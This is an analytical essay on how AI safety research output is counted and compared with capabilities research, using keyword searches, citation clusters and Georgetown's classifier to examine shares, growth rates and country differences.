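# Measuring whether AI safety research keeps pace with capabilities research

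## What is being compared, and with which indicators

AI safety research aims to make AI systems behave as intended or to prevent harm from them, while capabilities research aims to make them able to do more. If AI systems grow more capable faster than people learn to make them safe, the risk rises, so scientists, funders and governments ask whether safety research is keeping pace. In response to this concern, Singapore held a meeting to attract investment in safety research. The meeting produced *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its premise is that capabilities, deployment and revenues are rising faster than the ability to measure and manage the risks. *Inside the AI Index* (2026), a digest of the yearly AI survey by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, reaches much the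 same conclusion.

Papers are the obvious thing to count when checking whether safety research keeps pace with capabilities research, because they are public and dated, and databases already hold millions of them. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023) estimates that 1–3% of AI publications concern safety. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) puts the figure at about 2% of papers at the top machine learning venues, and other counts range from about 2% to over 8%. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), 70% of the AI researchers surveyed thought safety research should have a higher priority than it has.

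### From a corpus to a count

Bibliometrics applies statistics to data about publications, such as their dates, authors, topics and citations. *AI safety* (Juric, Sandic and Brcic, 2020) applied it early to safety research and found a marked rise in activity from 2015. Any such count starts from a corpus, the set of papers that the analyst searches. A corpus can be a bibliographic database with millions of entries or just the papers that a few conferences accepted.

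The analyst must then identify the safety papers. A keyword search returns every paper whose title or abstract contains a phrase like "AI safety", but misses safety papers that use other terms. Citation clustering depends less on vocabulary, because software groups papers by their citation links and the analyst then judges which groups concern safety. *The state of global AI safety research*, from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), lists several such clusters, including data poisoning, algorithmic fairness and the detection of unfamiliar inputs.

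A trained classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort new papers. According to ETO's *How we define AI safety tools*, the observatory wrote rough sorting rules based on keywords and on features such as publication year, and used the better rules to label a large training set. It then trained a classifier on those imperfect labels and ran it on all the English-language AI articles in its database. An analyst can also use a large language model without training it on labelled examples, by giving it a definition of safety research and having it judge each title and abstract. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* used this method in its count of papers at three machine learning conferences.

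All four methods make mistakes, and two numbers describe them. Precision is the fraction of papers labelled safety that really are safety papers. Recall is the fraction of real safety papers that get the label. Write TP for the safety papers that the classifier labels correctly, FP for other papers that it labels safety by mistake, and FN for the safety papers that it misses. Then:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

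The reported count equals the true count times recall divided by precision. Suppose that 200 papers out of 10,000 concern safety. A classifier correctly flags 160 of them, a recall of 80%, and wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,800, which is 98 papers. The reported count is then 258, with a precision of 62%, and the estimated share of safety papers is 2.6% instead of 2%. Safety papers are rare in most corpora, so even a low rate of false alarms is enough to distort the count badly. Growth rates would be less distorted than levels if the two error rates stayed constant, but they probably don't, since the vocabulary of AI research changes quickly.

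The arithmetic also depends on which papers are counted as safety papers. According to the documentation of ETO's *Research Almanac*, the observatory's public dashboard, this boundary is fuzzy and there is no objectively correct answer for a given article. *Thousands of AI Authors* told its respondents to include any AI-related research primarily aimed at minimising risks rather than at improving capabilities. The word "primarily" matters because some research does both. Training a model to follow instructions, for example, makes it both safer and more useful, so whether such work counts as safety research depends on how the definition is worded.

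Capabilities research is measured less well than safety research. Most counts do not try to identify it and instead use all research that is not about safety. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* defends this substitution for top machine learning venues, arguing that most of the 98% of papers there that are not about safety aim to make systems more powerful. The substitution looks wrong for a broad corpus. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports nearly 200,000 English-language articles on AI in medicine from 2019 to 2024, roughly a tenth of all AI research in the database. A paper on better tumour detection would count as non-safety research, but it has little bearing on whether general-purpose AI systems are advancing faster than people's ability to control them.

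Even the total number of AI publications is an estimate. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) runs an automatic topic classifier over OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly work, and finds about 258,000 AI publications within computer science for 2024. The country page of ETO's dashboard lists 459,932 AI articles with at least one author in China for 2019–2024 and gives that as 25% of the world total. This implies a world total of 1.8 to 1.9 million articles over six years, or about 300,000 a year on average, well above Stanford HAI's figure for 2024. The same set of safety papers would be a smaller share of the larger total.

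Both corpora leave out research published only in other languages, and ETO adds that much commercial and military research never becomes public. Our World in Data's *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2026), which republishes Georgetown's figures, warns that a lag leaves data for the latest years incomplete. The lag lowers any growth rate ending in those years, but it affects the safety share only if safety papers reach the database faster or slower than other papers.

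### The indicators

Let $S$ be the number of safety papers in a year and $N$ the number of all other papers in the same corpus. Take an invented field in which, over six years, $S$ goes from 10 to 80 and $N$ from 1,000 to 3,000. Four indicators describe a single year:

| Indicator | Formula | First year | Last year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count | $S$ | 10 | 80 |
| Annual share | $S/(S+N)$ | 1.0% | 2.6% |
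| Volume ratio | $N/S$ | 100:1 | 37.5:1 |
| Absolute gap | $N-S$ | 990 | 2,920 |

Three more describe change. Here $X_0$ is the first year's count, $X_n$ the count $n$ years later, and $n$ is 6:

| Indicator | Formula | Safety papers | Other papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth over the period | $X_n/X_0 - 1$ | 700% | 200% |
| Compound annual growth | $(X_n/X_0)^{1/n} - 1$ | 41% | 20% |
| Doubling time | $n \ln 2 / \ln(X_n/X_0)$ | 2.0 years | 3.8 years |

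Safety research in this field has more than kept pace by three indicators: its share more than doubled, the volume ratio fell by over 60%, and the number of safety papers grew twice as fast per year as the number of other papers. By the absolute gap, it has fallen far behind, because the field added almost 29 other papers to its yearly output for every safety paper it added. Both conclusions are correct, so a claim that safety is "keeping pace" or "falling behind" means little unless its author names the indicator.

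The absolute gap deserves the least weight, at least for a small field, because it isn't much use as a warning that safety research is falling behind. It widens as long as the number of other papers rises by more each year than the number of safety papers. When a field starts at 1% of the total, this can continue for decades even if the field grows much faster than the rest. If both growth rates in the example held, the gap would keep widening for about another 18 years, until safety papers made up roughly a third of the whole field.

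The annual share and the volume ratio carry the same information in two forms, since the share equals $1/(1+N/S)$. A pooled share is a different matter. It adds up several years before dividing:

$$\text{pooled share} = \frac{\sum S}{\sum (S+N)}$$

If the invented field grows steadily between the two end points, its pooled share over the seven yearly counts is 1.9%, while its share in the last year is 2.6%. The pooled share is lower because it includes the early years, and the faster the share rises, the larger this gap becomes. One count's pooled share will therefore differ from another's annual share even if both cover the same papers.

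Growth over a period has the opposite weakness, because a small starting number makes it look dramatic. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports that safety research grew 312% between 2018 and 2023 and, in the same list of findings, that it comprised only about 2% of AI research. A reader who saw only one of those figures would get a quite different picture from a reader who saw only the other. (Growth of 312% means a little over four times the starting count, a detail that is easy to get wrong.)

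The growth rate of safety papers also needs another growth rate to compare it with. Stanford HAI counted roughly 102,000 publications across all AI research in 2013 and about 258,000 in 2024. By the formulas above, that is compound growth of about 8.8% a year, with a doubling time of a little over eight years. The latest yearly increase was smaller, at 6.3%.

Keeping pace with research on large language models is much harder than keeping pace with AI research in general. ETO counts more than 130,000 articles on these models from 2019 to 2024 and reports growth of 886% over the period, which would mean a doubling time of about a year and a half. Safety papers could easily gain on AI research in general while losing ground to research on language models, and much of the current worry is about systems built on those models. None of the usual indicators would show this, because they all compare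 safety papers with the whole AI corpus or with the whole corpus minus safety.

### Effort, output and progress

Someone who asks whether safety research keeps pace may want to know about effort (the people and money that go in), output (the papers that come out) or progress (whether AI systems are getting safer). Counting papers directly measures only output.

Martin (1996), in *The Use of Multiple Indicators in the Assessment of Basic Research*, drew on years of assessing Britain's large scientific laboratories to distinguish scientific activity, production and progress. He judged the number of publications a reasonable measure of production but a much poorer measure of progress. Most papers add very little to knowledge and a few add a great deal, but a count weights them equally. Promotion rules and the publishing habits of an institution, country or research area also affect counts, and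 Martin warned against assuming that these influences are small or cancel out in large samples. He considered comparisons valid only between similar research groups, and safety research is not obviously similar to AI research as a whole.

Martin also considered using citations to give important papers more weight. He concluded that they indicate a paper's impact on other researchers more than its quality, and that they capture even this impact only partly. His remedy was to combine several imperfect indicators with extensive interviews of scientists in the field, and check whether they agreed.

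Martin used "progress" to mean contributions to knowledge. Those contributions make systems safer only if someone applies them. The Singapore Consensus observes that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and calls for stronger incentives for developers to adopt them.

The link between papers and progress is even weaker for capabilities research, because a company can build a much more capable model without publishing a paper. According to Stanford HAI, industry produced 91.6% of the notable AI models of 2025 on a list kept by the research institute Epoch AI, but only 11.5% of AI publications in 2024. Academic institutions produced 68.1% of the publications and almost none of the models. Several leading companies have also stopped disclosing the training code and dataset sizes of their largest systems.

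Effort can be measured in principle, and *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) tries to do so by counting the organisations that work on AI safety and their full-time staff. The count depends on which organisations the analyst knows of. One reader replied that dozens were missing, and the author agreed to work on adding the ones the reader had named.

Assessments of progress mostly have to rely on judgement rather than measurement. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), an essay with openly made-up graphs, offers the view that models have become better aligned with their developers' intentions as they became more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. Readers can accept or dispute this view without consulting paper counts.

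*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) shows what a real measure would have to look like. It models an irreversible loss of human control over AI as a hazard, meaning the chance per month that the catastrophe happens now if it has not happened yet. A hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, and the probability of catastrophe within that year is $1 - e^{-0.12}$, about 11%. Safety research lowers the hazard from then on, because knowledge gained now also protects later, stronger models. The paper's central unknown is how much a month of research lowers the hazard, which nobody has measured.

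The amount of protection a safety paper provides may change over time. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* cites an argument by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that current models make safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago. If he is right, a safety paper from 2026 may provide more protection than one from 2020, and safety research could progress faster even if the number of papers stayed flat. But developers also use the same models to speed up capabilities work.

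## Early counts by keyword and by citation cluster

The first people to count AI safety papers searched bibliographic databases for phrases. Juric and colleagues, who found the rise in activity from 2015, wrote thirteen queries on topics ranging from robustness to AI policy. They tuned the queries on Scopus, a large commercial index of scholarly work, until about 90% of a sample of the results looked relevant. Then they ran them on Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar for papers from 1985 to 2019. Five of the queries give an idea of the whole set:

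| Topic | What a paper had to contain |
|---|---|
| AI safety in general | "AI safety" or "safe AI" |
| Robustness to attack | "adversarial examples" (inputs altered to fool a system) |
| Interpretability | "interpretable" or "interpretability", plus "artificial intelligence" |
| Accepting correction or shutdown | "interruptibility" or "corrigibility", plus "AI" and "risk" |
| Value alignment | "value alignment" or "alignment problem", plus "artificial" and "ethics" |

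The 90% target is for precision. Juric and colleagues did not measure recall, and some of the words that kept precision high must have lowered recall. For example, the value alignment query misses technical papers on value alignment that never mention ethics. Verifiability has no separate query because none they tried gave clean enough results.

Interpretability and explainability contributed most to the growth they found, and there were almost no papers on AI policy before 2018. It is unclear how much of this was safety research in today's sense. The journal with the most technical papers was *Expert Systems with Applications*, and 929 papers had the keyword "fuzzy systems", an older technique for reasoning with imprecise categories. Many of these researchers were probably describing a model as interpretable rather than trying to prevent harm.

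Juric and colleagues warned that the number of publishing outlets had also grown, which raises any publication count. They had no comparable series for AI research as a whole, so the rise from 2015 is evidence that safety research was growing, but not that it was growing faster than the field overall.

### Four-fifths of a literature in five years

Researchers still use the method. Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan (2025), in *Global Trends and Governance Insights in AI Safety*, searched Scopus for "AI safety" or "safe AI" in titles, abstracts and keywords, the same phrases as the first query in the table above. They analysed 608 publications from 1995 to June 2025 and reported that 81.58% had appeared in the last five years.

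That percentage sounds dramatic, but any literature that grows quickly will produce one like it. Suppose that yearly output has grown at a steady rate $g$ for a long time. If this year's output is 1, last year's was $1/(1+g)$, the year before that $1/(1+g)^2$, and so on. The share of the whole literature that falls in the last five years is then:

$$\frac{\sum_{k=0}^{4}(1+g)^{-k}}{\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}(1+g)^{-k}} = 1-(1+g)^{-5}$$

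Setting this equal to 0.8158 gives $(1+g)^5 \approx 5.43$, so $g$ is about 40% a year. (The data stop in June 2025, so the "five years" are really about four and a half, which would put $g$ nearer 46%.)

Whether 40% is fast depends on what else was growing. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, counted every main-track paper that ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics accepted, and the total rose from 6,946 in 2020 to 20,160 in 2025. That is 24% a year. Stanford HAI's figures for all AI publications and ETO's for articles on large language models supply two more comparisons. The last column applies the formula to each growth rate:

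| Literature | Growth per year | Implied share in the last five years |
|---|---|---|
| All AI publications, 2013–2024 | 8.8% | 34% |
| All papers at ten conferences, 2020–2025 | 24% | 66% |
| "AI safety" or "safe AI" in Scopus | 40% | 82% |
| Articles on large language models, 2019–2024 | 58% | 90% |

On these numbers, the safety literature grew much faster than AI research in general but more slowly than research on language models. The comparison is rough because the rows come from different databases and periods. Azmi and colleagues offer no comparison for their 81.58% figure, so it isn't evidence on whether safety research is keeping pace. Some general machine learning venues have grown about as fast as the safety literature. According to *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026), the International Conference on Learning Representations accepted 198 papers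 in 2017 and roughly nineteen times as many in 2025, an increase of about 44% a year.

The yearly counts in the Scopus study are more informative than its headline figure. They were 38, 47 and 45 for 2020 to 2022, then 86 in 2023 and 198 in 2024. Output changed little over the first three years, then more than quadrupled in the next two. Part of that increase may come from a change in vocabulary, which a phrase count can't distinguish from growth in the research. For example, someone working on adversarial examples had more reason to use the phrase "AI safety" in 2024 than in 2016.

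*Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* (2025) reports 5,193,154 AI-related publications since 2000 in the same database, Scopus. The 608 safety papers are about 0.01% of that total, or one paper in 8,500, which is far too low to be a believable safety share. The two searches differ too much in breadth. The total includes any paper containing at least one of 203 terms, among them "image processing" and "genetic algorithm", while the safety set includes only papers containing one of two exact phrases.

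### Errors in both directions

The choice of search phrases affects the count even between two studies of "AI safety". Azmi and colleagues found only 74 publications dated 2019 or earlier. Juric and colleagues, whose search also ended with 2019, found 3,052 papers with the keyword "machine learning" alone, about forty times as many. Their search used more databases, and most of its queries could match text outside the title, abstract and keywords, but much of the difference must come from the eleven or so extra topics it covered.

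Broad search terms bring in papers that have nothing to do with safety. For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched Scopus and Web of Science for AI papers containing any word that begins with "safe", "robust" or "align", along with terms for the stages of a system's life, such as design or deployment. "Align" also matches papers on lining up medical images or genetic sequences, and "robust" matches any claim that a method works well on noisy data. The search returned 2,666 papers, and they added 117 more by following citations from 11 influential papers. They screened all of these by title and abstract, read the full text of those that remained, and kept 383.

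At most 14% of the search results made the final set, and probably fewer, since some of its 383 papers may have come from the citation trail. Not all the rejected papers were irrelevant to safety. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also excluded papers whose contribution applied only to one narrow application, and another analyst might have counted some of those as safety research. Still, counting every search result would have given a total about seven times the size of the final set.

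Even narrow search phrases can return publications that don't belong in the count. The set of 608 publications that Azmi and colleagues compiled includes 15 conference reviews and an erratum. One of its twenty most-cited publications is a review of methods for estimating the state of aircraft batteries.

Safety papers that don't use the search terms are harder to notice because they never appear in the results. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives a small example. A safety case is a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a given use. The review selected 112 studies through a systematic search, then added seven relevant papers that the search had missed. Several of the seven used terminology older than the current safety case vocabulary, and some were not in the databases. The reviewers could add only papers they already knew to look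 for, so the search may have missed more.

These two kinds of error can partly cancel in a total, which makes a keyword count look more accurate than it is. Keyword selection is still common because it takes little effort and anyone can rerun it. Roytburg and Miller used a keyword filter in their 2026 study of safety and ethics research.

### Grouping papers by their citations

Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, tried to rely less on vocabulary. They worked at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which had built a map of the world's scientific literature from citations. CSET's *Creating a map of science and measuring the role of AI* defines a research cluster as a group of publications that cite one another more than they cite publications in other clusters.

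Rahkovsky, Toney and colleagues (2021), in *AI Research Funding Portfolios and Extreme Growth*, describe how CSET found these clusters. They began with about 55 million articles that each had at least one reference and one citation, joined by 1.4 billion links. An algorithm divided this network to maximise its modularity, which is the density of links inside the clusters minus the density expected if articles were grouped at random. They dissolved every cluster of fewer than 50 articles and assigned each leftover article to the cluster it shared the most links with. This produced about 127,000 clusters covering 104.9 million articles. Nobody chose the topics beforehand, so an analyst has to search for the safety clusters.

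Toner and Acharya looked for three kinds of technical work. Robustness research deals with systems that usually work but fail under attack or in unfamiliar conditions. Interpretability research is meant to make a model's inner workings understandable to people. Reward learning has a system infer what its objective should be, often from human behaviour or feedback, instead of having a programmer specify it.

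Their search still began with keywords, such as "adversarial example", "imitation learning" and words beginning with "explainab". They left out "distributional shift", a term for a change between the data a model learned from and the data it meets in use, because researchers use it across so much of machine learning. The keywords only had to find the right neighbourhood. Toner and Acharya kept each cluster in which at least 5% of the papers contained a keyword and at least 50% were about AI, which left 42. They read the titles of 20 to 30 recent papers from each and discarded clusters on other subjects, including one or more on spelling correction (the keyword "error correction" was probably to blame). For the 13 that remained, they judged the titles and abstracts of a random sample of papers and dropped any cluster in which fewer than 40% were relevant. Eight clusters passed:

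| Area | Clusters | Papers | Estimated relevant, by cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 3 | 6,154 | 79–96% |
| Interpretability | 2 | 5,004 | 79–86% |
| Reward learning | 3 | 4,039 | 62–81% |

The eight safety clusters contain 15,197 papers, while the nearly 2,000 clusters consisting mostly of AI papers contain over 1.9 million. The ratio is 0.8%, or about 0.7% after removing the papers that Toner and Acharya's samples suggest were irrelevant. They concluded that safety research "may make up less than 1 percent of AI research overall". Unlike the Scopus comparison, this one uses the same kind of unit for safety research and for AI research as a whole. But it pools all years, so it doesn't show whether safety's share is rising or falling. Toner and Acharya chart the growth of each safety area, and robustness went from almost no papers before 2014 to a rapid rise from about 2017, but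 they don't compare this growth with that of AI research as a whole.

Citation clustering recovers papers that a phrase search misses. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2015), one of the two most-cited papers in the robustness clusters, had more than 6,000 citations when Toner and Acharya wrote. The search for "AI safety" or "safe AI" cannot have returned it, because the most-cited publication in the 2025 Scopus set had 104 citations.

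### Safety papers in other clusters

Toner and Acharya acknowledge that the main weakness of a cluster count is recall, since it can miss relevant papers. For example, a paper on reward learning that uses deep reinforcement learning may be in a cluster about ordinary deep reinforcement learning, and they would not count that cluster.

Toner and Acharya's tables allow a rough estimate of some of the safety papers their count missed. Multiplying the size of each of the five rejected clusters by its share of relevant papers gives a total of about 530. Another cluster held 1,268 papers on the risks and future of AI, and they judged 41% of them, or about 520, relevant. They described this cluster in an appendix but left it out of the count because fewer than half of its papers were AI papers under CSET's definition. It includes *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), one of the best-known research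 agendas in the field. The count does include a cluster of 2,252 papers that mostly concern robots learning from human demonstrations, though Toner and Acharya called its inclusion a borderline decision.

Nobody estimated how many safety papers were missed in the clusters that never reached the list of 42, but the number could be large. If just 1% of the papers in all the other AI clusters concerned safety, that would be nearly 19,000 papers, more than the eight chosen clusters contain. A cluster with that share of safety papers could easily fall below the 5% keyword threshold, in which case nobody would have read any of its titles.

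Evidence from elsewhere suggests that such scattering is normal. Rahkovsky and colleagues tested their clusters on review articles, reasoning that a review usually covers one coherent topic. On average, only about 24% of a review's references fell in the same cluster as the review. Bascur, Verberne and colleagues (2024), in *Which topics are best represented by science maps?*, point to a cause: a paper usually has several topics but can typically belong to only one cluster. They checked how well clusters of 2.9 million biomedical papers matched librarians' subject headings. The clusters matched headings for diseases and organisms well but matched those for geographical entities and information science poorly. They also cite earlier work in which papers on invasive species clustered around particular organisms instead of around the field of invasion biology.

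In citation clustering, AI safety probably resembles invasion biology more than it resembles a disease. Researchers pursue it with many different techniques, and their papers tend to cite earlier work on the same technique. Adversarial examples are an exception because almost everyone who studies them cites the same few founding papers, and the topic produced the largest and purest of the eight clusters. The biomedical results may not apply exactly to computer science, but they are a good reason not to treat a shortage of clusters as a shortage of research. *Use of diverse data sources to control which topics emerge* (2024) notes that someone looking for research about a given country on such a map will find few or no clusters about it.

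The "less than 1 percent" figure is therefore better read as the share of AI research in clusters devoted to three safety topics. It is probably too low as an estimate of all safety research, even before adding topics that Toner and Acharya did not search for.

Researchers cannot simply extend Toner and Acharya's count to later years, because new papers keep changing the citation network. CSET rebuilt the map in August 2021, so the eight clusters no longer existed in their original form when the brief came out. Toner and Acharya listed the closest match for each. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Big changes to the Map of Science* describes a later rebuild and explains that clusters based only on citations sometimes joined articles on very different subjects because one happened to cite another. The new map also requires similar wording in titles and abstracts, and its nearly 92,000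 clusters do not correspond one-to-one to the old ones. A trend measured across these versions would reflect changes in cluster boundaries as well as growth in safety research. Georgetown used its trained classifier instead for its later counts of safety research.

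## Georgetown's count across all English-language AI research

Georgetown's trained classifier labels each paper separately, so a safety paper counts even if its citations would place it in a cluster about something else. Georgetown's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) built the classifier for its Research Almanac, which launched in May 2023. ETO's *Introducing Research Almanac* gives the share of English-language AI research that concerns safety as an example of what users could look up. ETO has since published figures for 2017–2022, 2018–2023 and 2019–2024.

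### How ETO finds the safety papers

The count starts from the Merged Academic Corpus, a private database. According to ETO's *Documentation*, it holds over 280 million articles from five sources, including OpenAlex, the preprint server arXiv and the commercial index The Lens. The same paper often appears in several sources. Software merges two records if they share at least two of title, abstract, reference list and digital identifier, or if they share one of these plus the year or the authors' surnames. The merged record takes the earliest year, so a 2022 preprint that a conference published in 2023 counts once, for 2022.

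Another program then picks out the AI papers, using a method from *Identifying the Development and Application of Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Text* (Dunham, Melot and Murdick, 2020). Authors tag their arXiv preprints by subject, and editors review the tags. Dunham and colleagues trained a language model on these tags to recognise papers in six AI subjects, such as machine learning and robotics, and ran it on larger databases. On preprints held back from training, the model had a precision of 83% and a recall of 85%. Their own repeatedly revised list of 100 search terms had a recall of only 43%. ETO has since replaced the underlying model but still trains on the tags.

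The 2020 program did worse on older papers, mainly because fewer of its training examples came from those years. If the current program misses a larger share of AI papers from 2017 than from 2022, AI research will appear to have grown faster than it did. Safety research will too, because ETO counts a paper as safety research only if it also classifies it as AI research. This bias should distort the growth rates more than safety's share of AI research.

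The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) wrote its own definition of safety research for its classifier. The definition covers research focused on making AI systems do their intended job, with few harmful side effects, in real use. This includes work on robustness, explainability, unwanted bias, alignment with human values, monitoring, and testing in the setting where a system will operate. Most work on privacy-preserving machine learning does not count, and public policy research is less likely to. The definition ordinarily excludes research agendas, which would probably rule out *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. ETO calls the definition "broad by design" and warns that someone worried mainly about longer-term dangers may have a different body of work in mind.

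Staff applied the definition to the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles. Other Georgetown researchers independently labelled 256 of these using the same definition, and the two sets of labels agreed 75% of the time.

The classifier learned from "weak" labels, which 83 sorting rules assigned and no one checked individually. ETO kept only rules with a precision of at least 74% on a development set. Most rules relied on wording or dates, but 14 used groups of similarly worded papers. On average, about five rules labeled each paper, and they conflicted on roughly a tenth of papers.

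Measured against hand labels, the finished classifier had a precision of 73.1% and a recall of 79.8%. At these rates, the papers it wrongly included would outnumber the ones it missed, making the count about 9% too high. The real excess may be larger, because precision usually falls when the papers sought are rarer. ETO's published scores imply that about 30% of the papers in this test concerned safety, roughly ten times the rate in AI research as a whole.

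Semafor's news report on the first figures, *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research*, raised a different concern, about funding. ETO's parent centre had received over $100 million from Open Philanthropy, a charity whose main backer is a prominent advocate of AI safety. Such a funder might welcome a low figure because it makes the field look neglected. But ETO chose a broad definition, which raises the figure, so there is little sign of a slant towards a low count.

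### How safety papers quadrupled while their share stayed at 2%

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) first reported that safety research grew 315% between 2017 and 2022, then that it grew 312% between 2018 and 2023, with an especially big jump in the last year. Both times, it put safety's share of AI research at about 2%. The last row of this table is calculated from ETO's current country figures, except for the US percentage, which ETO states directly.

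| Period | Safety articles | Share of AI research | Safety articles with a US author |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | about 30,000 | 2% | 40% |
| 2018–2023 | about 45,000 | about 2% | 30% |
| 2019–2024 | about 56,000 (derived) | about 3% (derived) | 21% |

The 11,829 safety articles with a US author are 21% of all safety articles, so the total is about 56,000. ETO's figures for China imply a total of 1.84 million AI articles, which makes safety's share 3.1%. Because ETO rounds its percentages, the true share could be from 2.9% to 3.2%. Other rows of the tables give nearly the same totals. China's 12% share of safety articles also implies about 56,000, and the US share of AI articles implies 1.87 million.

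(Adding up the countries instead would give the wrong total. A paper with authors in two countries counts once for each, and a paper with no known country doesn't count at all. Our World in Data calculates its world totals from Georgetown's country figures, so they probably have both problems.)

The safety share stayed low in the first release partly because AI research was growing too. ETO's *The state of global AI research* gives about 1.2 million AI articles for 2017–2022 and growth of 121%. Safety articles therefore rose to 4.15 times their starting number while AI articles rose to 2.21 times theirs. The annual share in 2022, compared with 2017, was:

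$$\frac{1+3.15}{1+1.21} \approx 1.88$$

Safety's share of each year's papers nearly doubled in five years. ETO's 2% figure doesn't show this because it pools all six years. If both literatures grew at a steady rate, the annual share rose from about 1.7% in 2017 to 3.2% in 2022. Safety research also grew faster than each of the three large subfields ETO tracked over the same period: computer vision (121%), language processing (104%) and robotics (54%).

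Rounding may also have hidden an increase between the first two releases, which both gave the share as 2%. Dividing the first release's 30,000 articles by 1.2 million gives a pooled share of 2.5%, which ETO reported as 2%. For the second release's 45,000 articles to round to 2%, the AI total would have had to exceed 1.8 million, 50% more than in a period that began only one year earlier. The pooled share was more likely already above 2.5%. The three releases are therefore consistent with a share that rose throughout.

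### What the 2025 database revision changed

ETO's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* describes changes made to the database in October 2025. A new system for linking authors to institutions added more than 3.5 million country affiliations and corrected others. ETO also removed its Web of Science data, losing about 7% of publications. It found the loss fairly even across regions and fields, but warned that the corrected affiliations had lowered some publication counts.

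The count of American safety articles seems to be one of those that fell. ETO's earlier percentages imply about 12,000 US safety articles for 2017–2022 and 13,500 for 2018–2023, but the current table has 11,829 for 2019–2024. The count should have risen, because the new period replaces 2018 with 2024, when American output was almost certainly higher. Losing Web of Science might explain half of the drop, and the corrected affiliations probably explain much of the rest.

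This makes it risky to compare figures from different releases. Within the current data, the US safety share rose between 2019 and 2024, because safety articles grew 66% while AI articles grew 35%. Comparing the share implied by the first release, about 5.6% of American AI research, with the 4.5% in the current tables would wrongly suggest a decline. The fall in the American share of the world's safety research, from 40% to 21%, is unreliable for the same reason, though some of it is probably real.

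The counts for older years also change between releases, because ETO keeps adding papers as its sources catch up. If growth was steady, the first release implies about 2,200 safety articles in 2017 and 2,900 in 2018. Growth of 312% from 2018 would then give about 12,000 in 2023. Dropping the 2017 articles and adding those from 2023 brings the six-year total to about 40,000, but ETO reported 45,000. Rounding could explain part of the difference, and late additions to earlier years probably explain some of the rest.

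The corrected data allow only a rough estimate of how fast safety research has grown worldwide. One approach is to compare the totals for two six-year periods that start a year apart. If the field grows steadily, the later total is larger by one year's percentage growth. The rise from 45,000 to 56,000 articles therefore implies growth of 25% a year, or about 200% over five years. Cutting the older total by 7% to allow for the loss of Web of Science raises the five-year estimate to about 340%.

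The country tables suggest slower growth. For the ten countries with the most safety articles, the average growth weighted by output is about 160%. But these countries account for at most 57% of the world's safety articles, and the number of other articles may have grown faster. Many of those other articles may lack a known country. ETO warns that publications and their metadata arrive late and that the latest two years may be materially incomplete, so new papers without affiliations could be lowering the country rates.

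The evidence is therefore consistent with safety research growing by anywhere from about 160% to 340%, and it neither confirms nor refutes the older figure of 312%. It is clearer that safety research grew faster than AI research as a whole. The same weighted calculation for the ten countries with the most AI articles gives growth of about 80%, half the lowest estimate for safety.

### American and Chinese safety research

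Comparing the safety table with the Emerging Technology Observatory's table for all AI research gives each country's safety share. The first and last columns below are derived.

| Country | Safety share, 2019–2024 | Growth, safety | Growth, all AI | Annual share in 2024 compared with 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4.5% | 66% | 35% | 1.2 times |
| Germany | 3.9% | 139% | 43% | 1.7 times |
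| United Kingdom | 3.2% | 119% | 48% | 1.5 times |
| Japan | 1.6% | 130% | 14% | 2.0 times |
| China | 1.5% | 365% | 119% | 2.1 times |
| India | 1.2% | 1,481% | 212% | 5.1 times |

Over the six years, safety's share of AI research was three times as large in the United States as in China. Semafor reported a similar contrast for 2017–2021, with 5% for American papers and 1% for Chinese ones. The current figures still round to 5% and 1%.

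The six-year totals make the American lead look larger than it was by 2024. Assuming steady growth, American output rose from about 1,500 safety articles in 2019 to 2,500 in 2024, while Chinese output rose from about 460 to 2,100. By this estimate, the two countries published fairly similar numbers of safety articles in 2024, although China's share was still much lower because it publishes so many more AI papers. India's 1,481% growth came from a small base, only about 65 articles by the same calculation.

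Safety research grew faster than AI research overall in every country in the table, and also in Canada, France and Italy. Because the safety share rose within each of these nine large producers, the worldwide rise can't be due only to a shift in which countries publish most. That shift actually slowed the rise, because China and India, whose AI output grew fastest, have the lowest safety shares in the table.

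### Most of the other 97% is not frontier research

Dunham and colleagues looked for papers that apply AI as well as papers that develop it, which is why medicine can make up a tenth of the total. Applied work has been growing quickly, which lowers the safety share. In the Emerging Technology Observatory's table for AI in medicine, American output grew 129% between 2019 and 2024, about twice as fast as American safety research.

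Removing every medical paper from the denominator would raise the worldwide safety share only from 3.1% to about 3.4%. Even 3.4% may be slightly too high, because some medical papers, such as those on explaining a diagnosis, may also count as safety research. But medicine is only one application of AI. The State Grid Corporation of China, an electricity utility, is among the ten companies with the most AI articles. It published 1,834 in six years, more than Meta or the chip maker Nvidia.

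ETO counts 2.3 articles on large language models for every safety article. If all non-safety AI research is counted instead, the ratio is about 32 to one. Neither ratio is a good measure of the balance between safety and capabilities. Some of the language model papers are themselves about safety, and many of the safety papers concern image classifiers or other systems unrelated to language models. The choice of comparison group changes the ratio by a factor of about fourteen, far more than any plausible error in classifying the articles.

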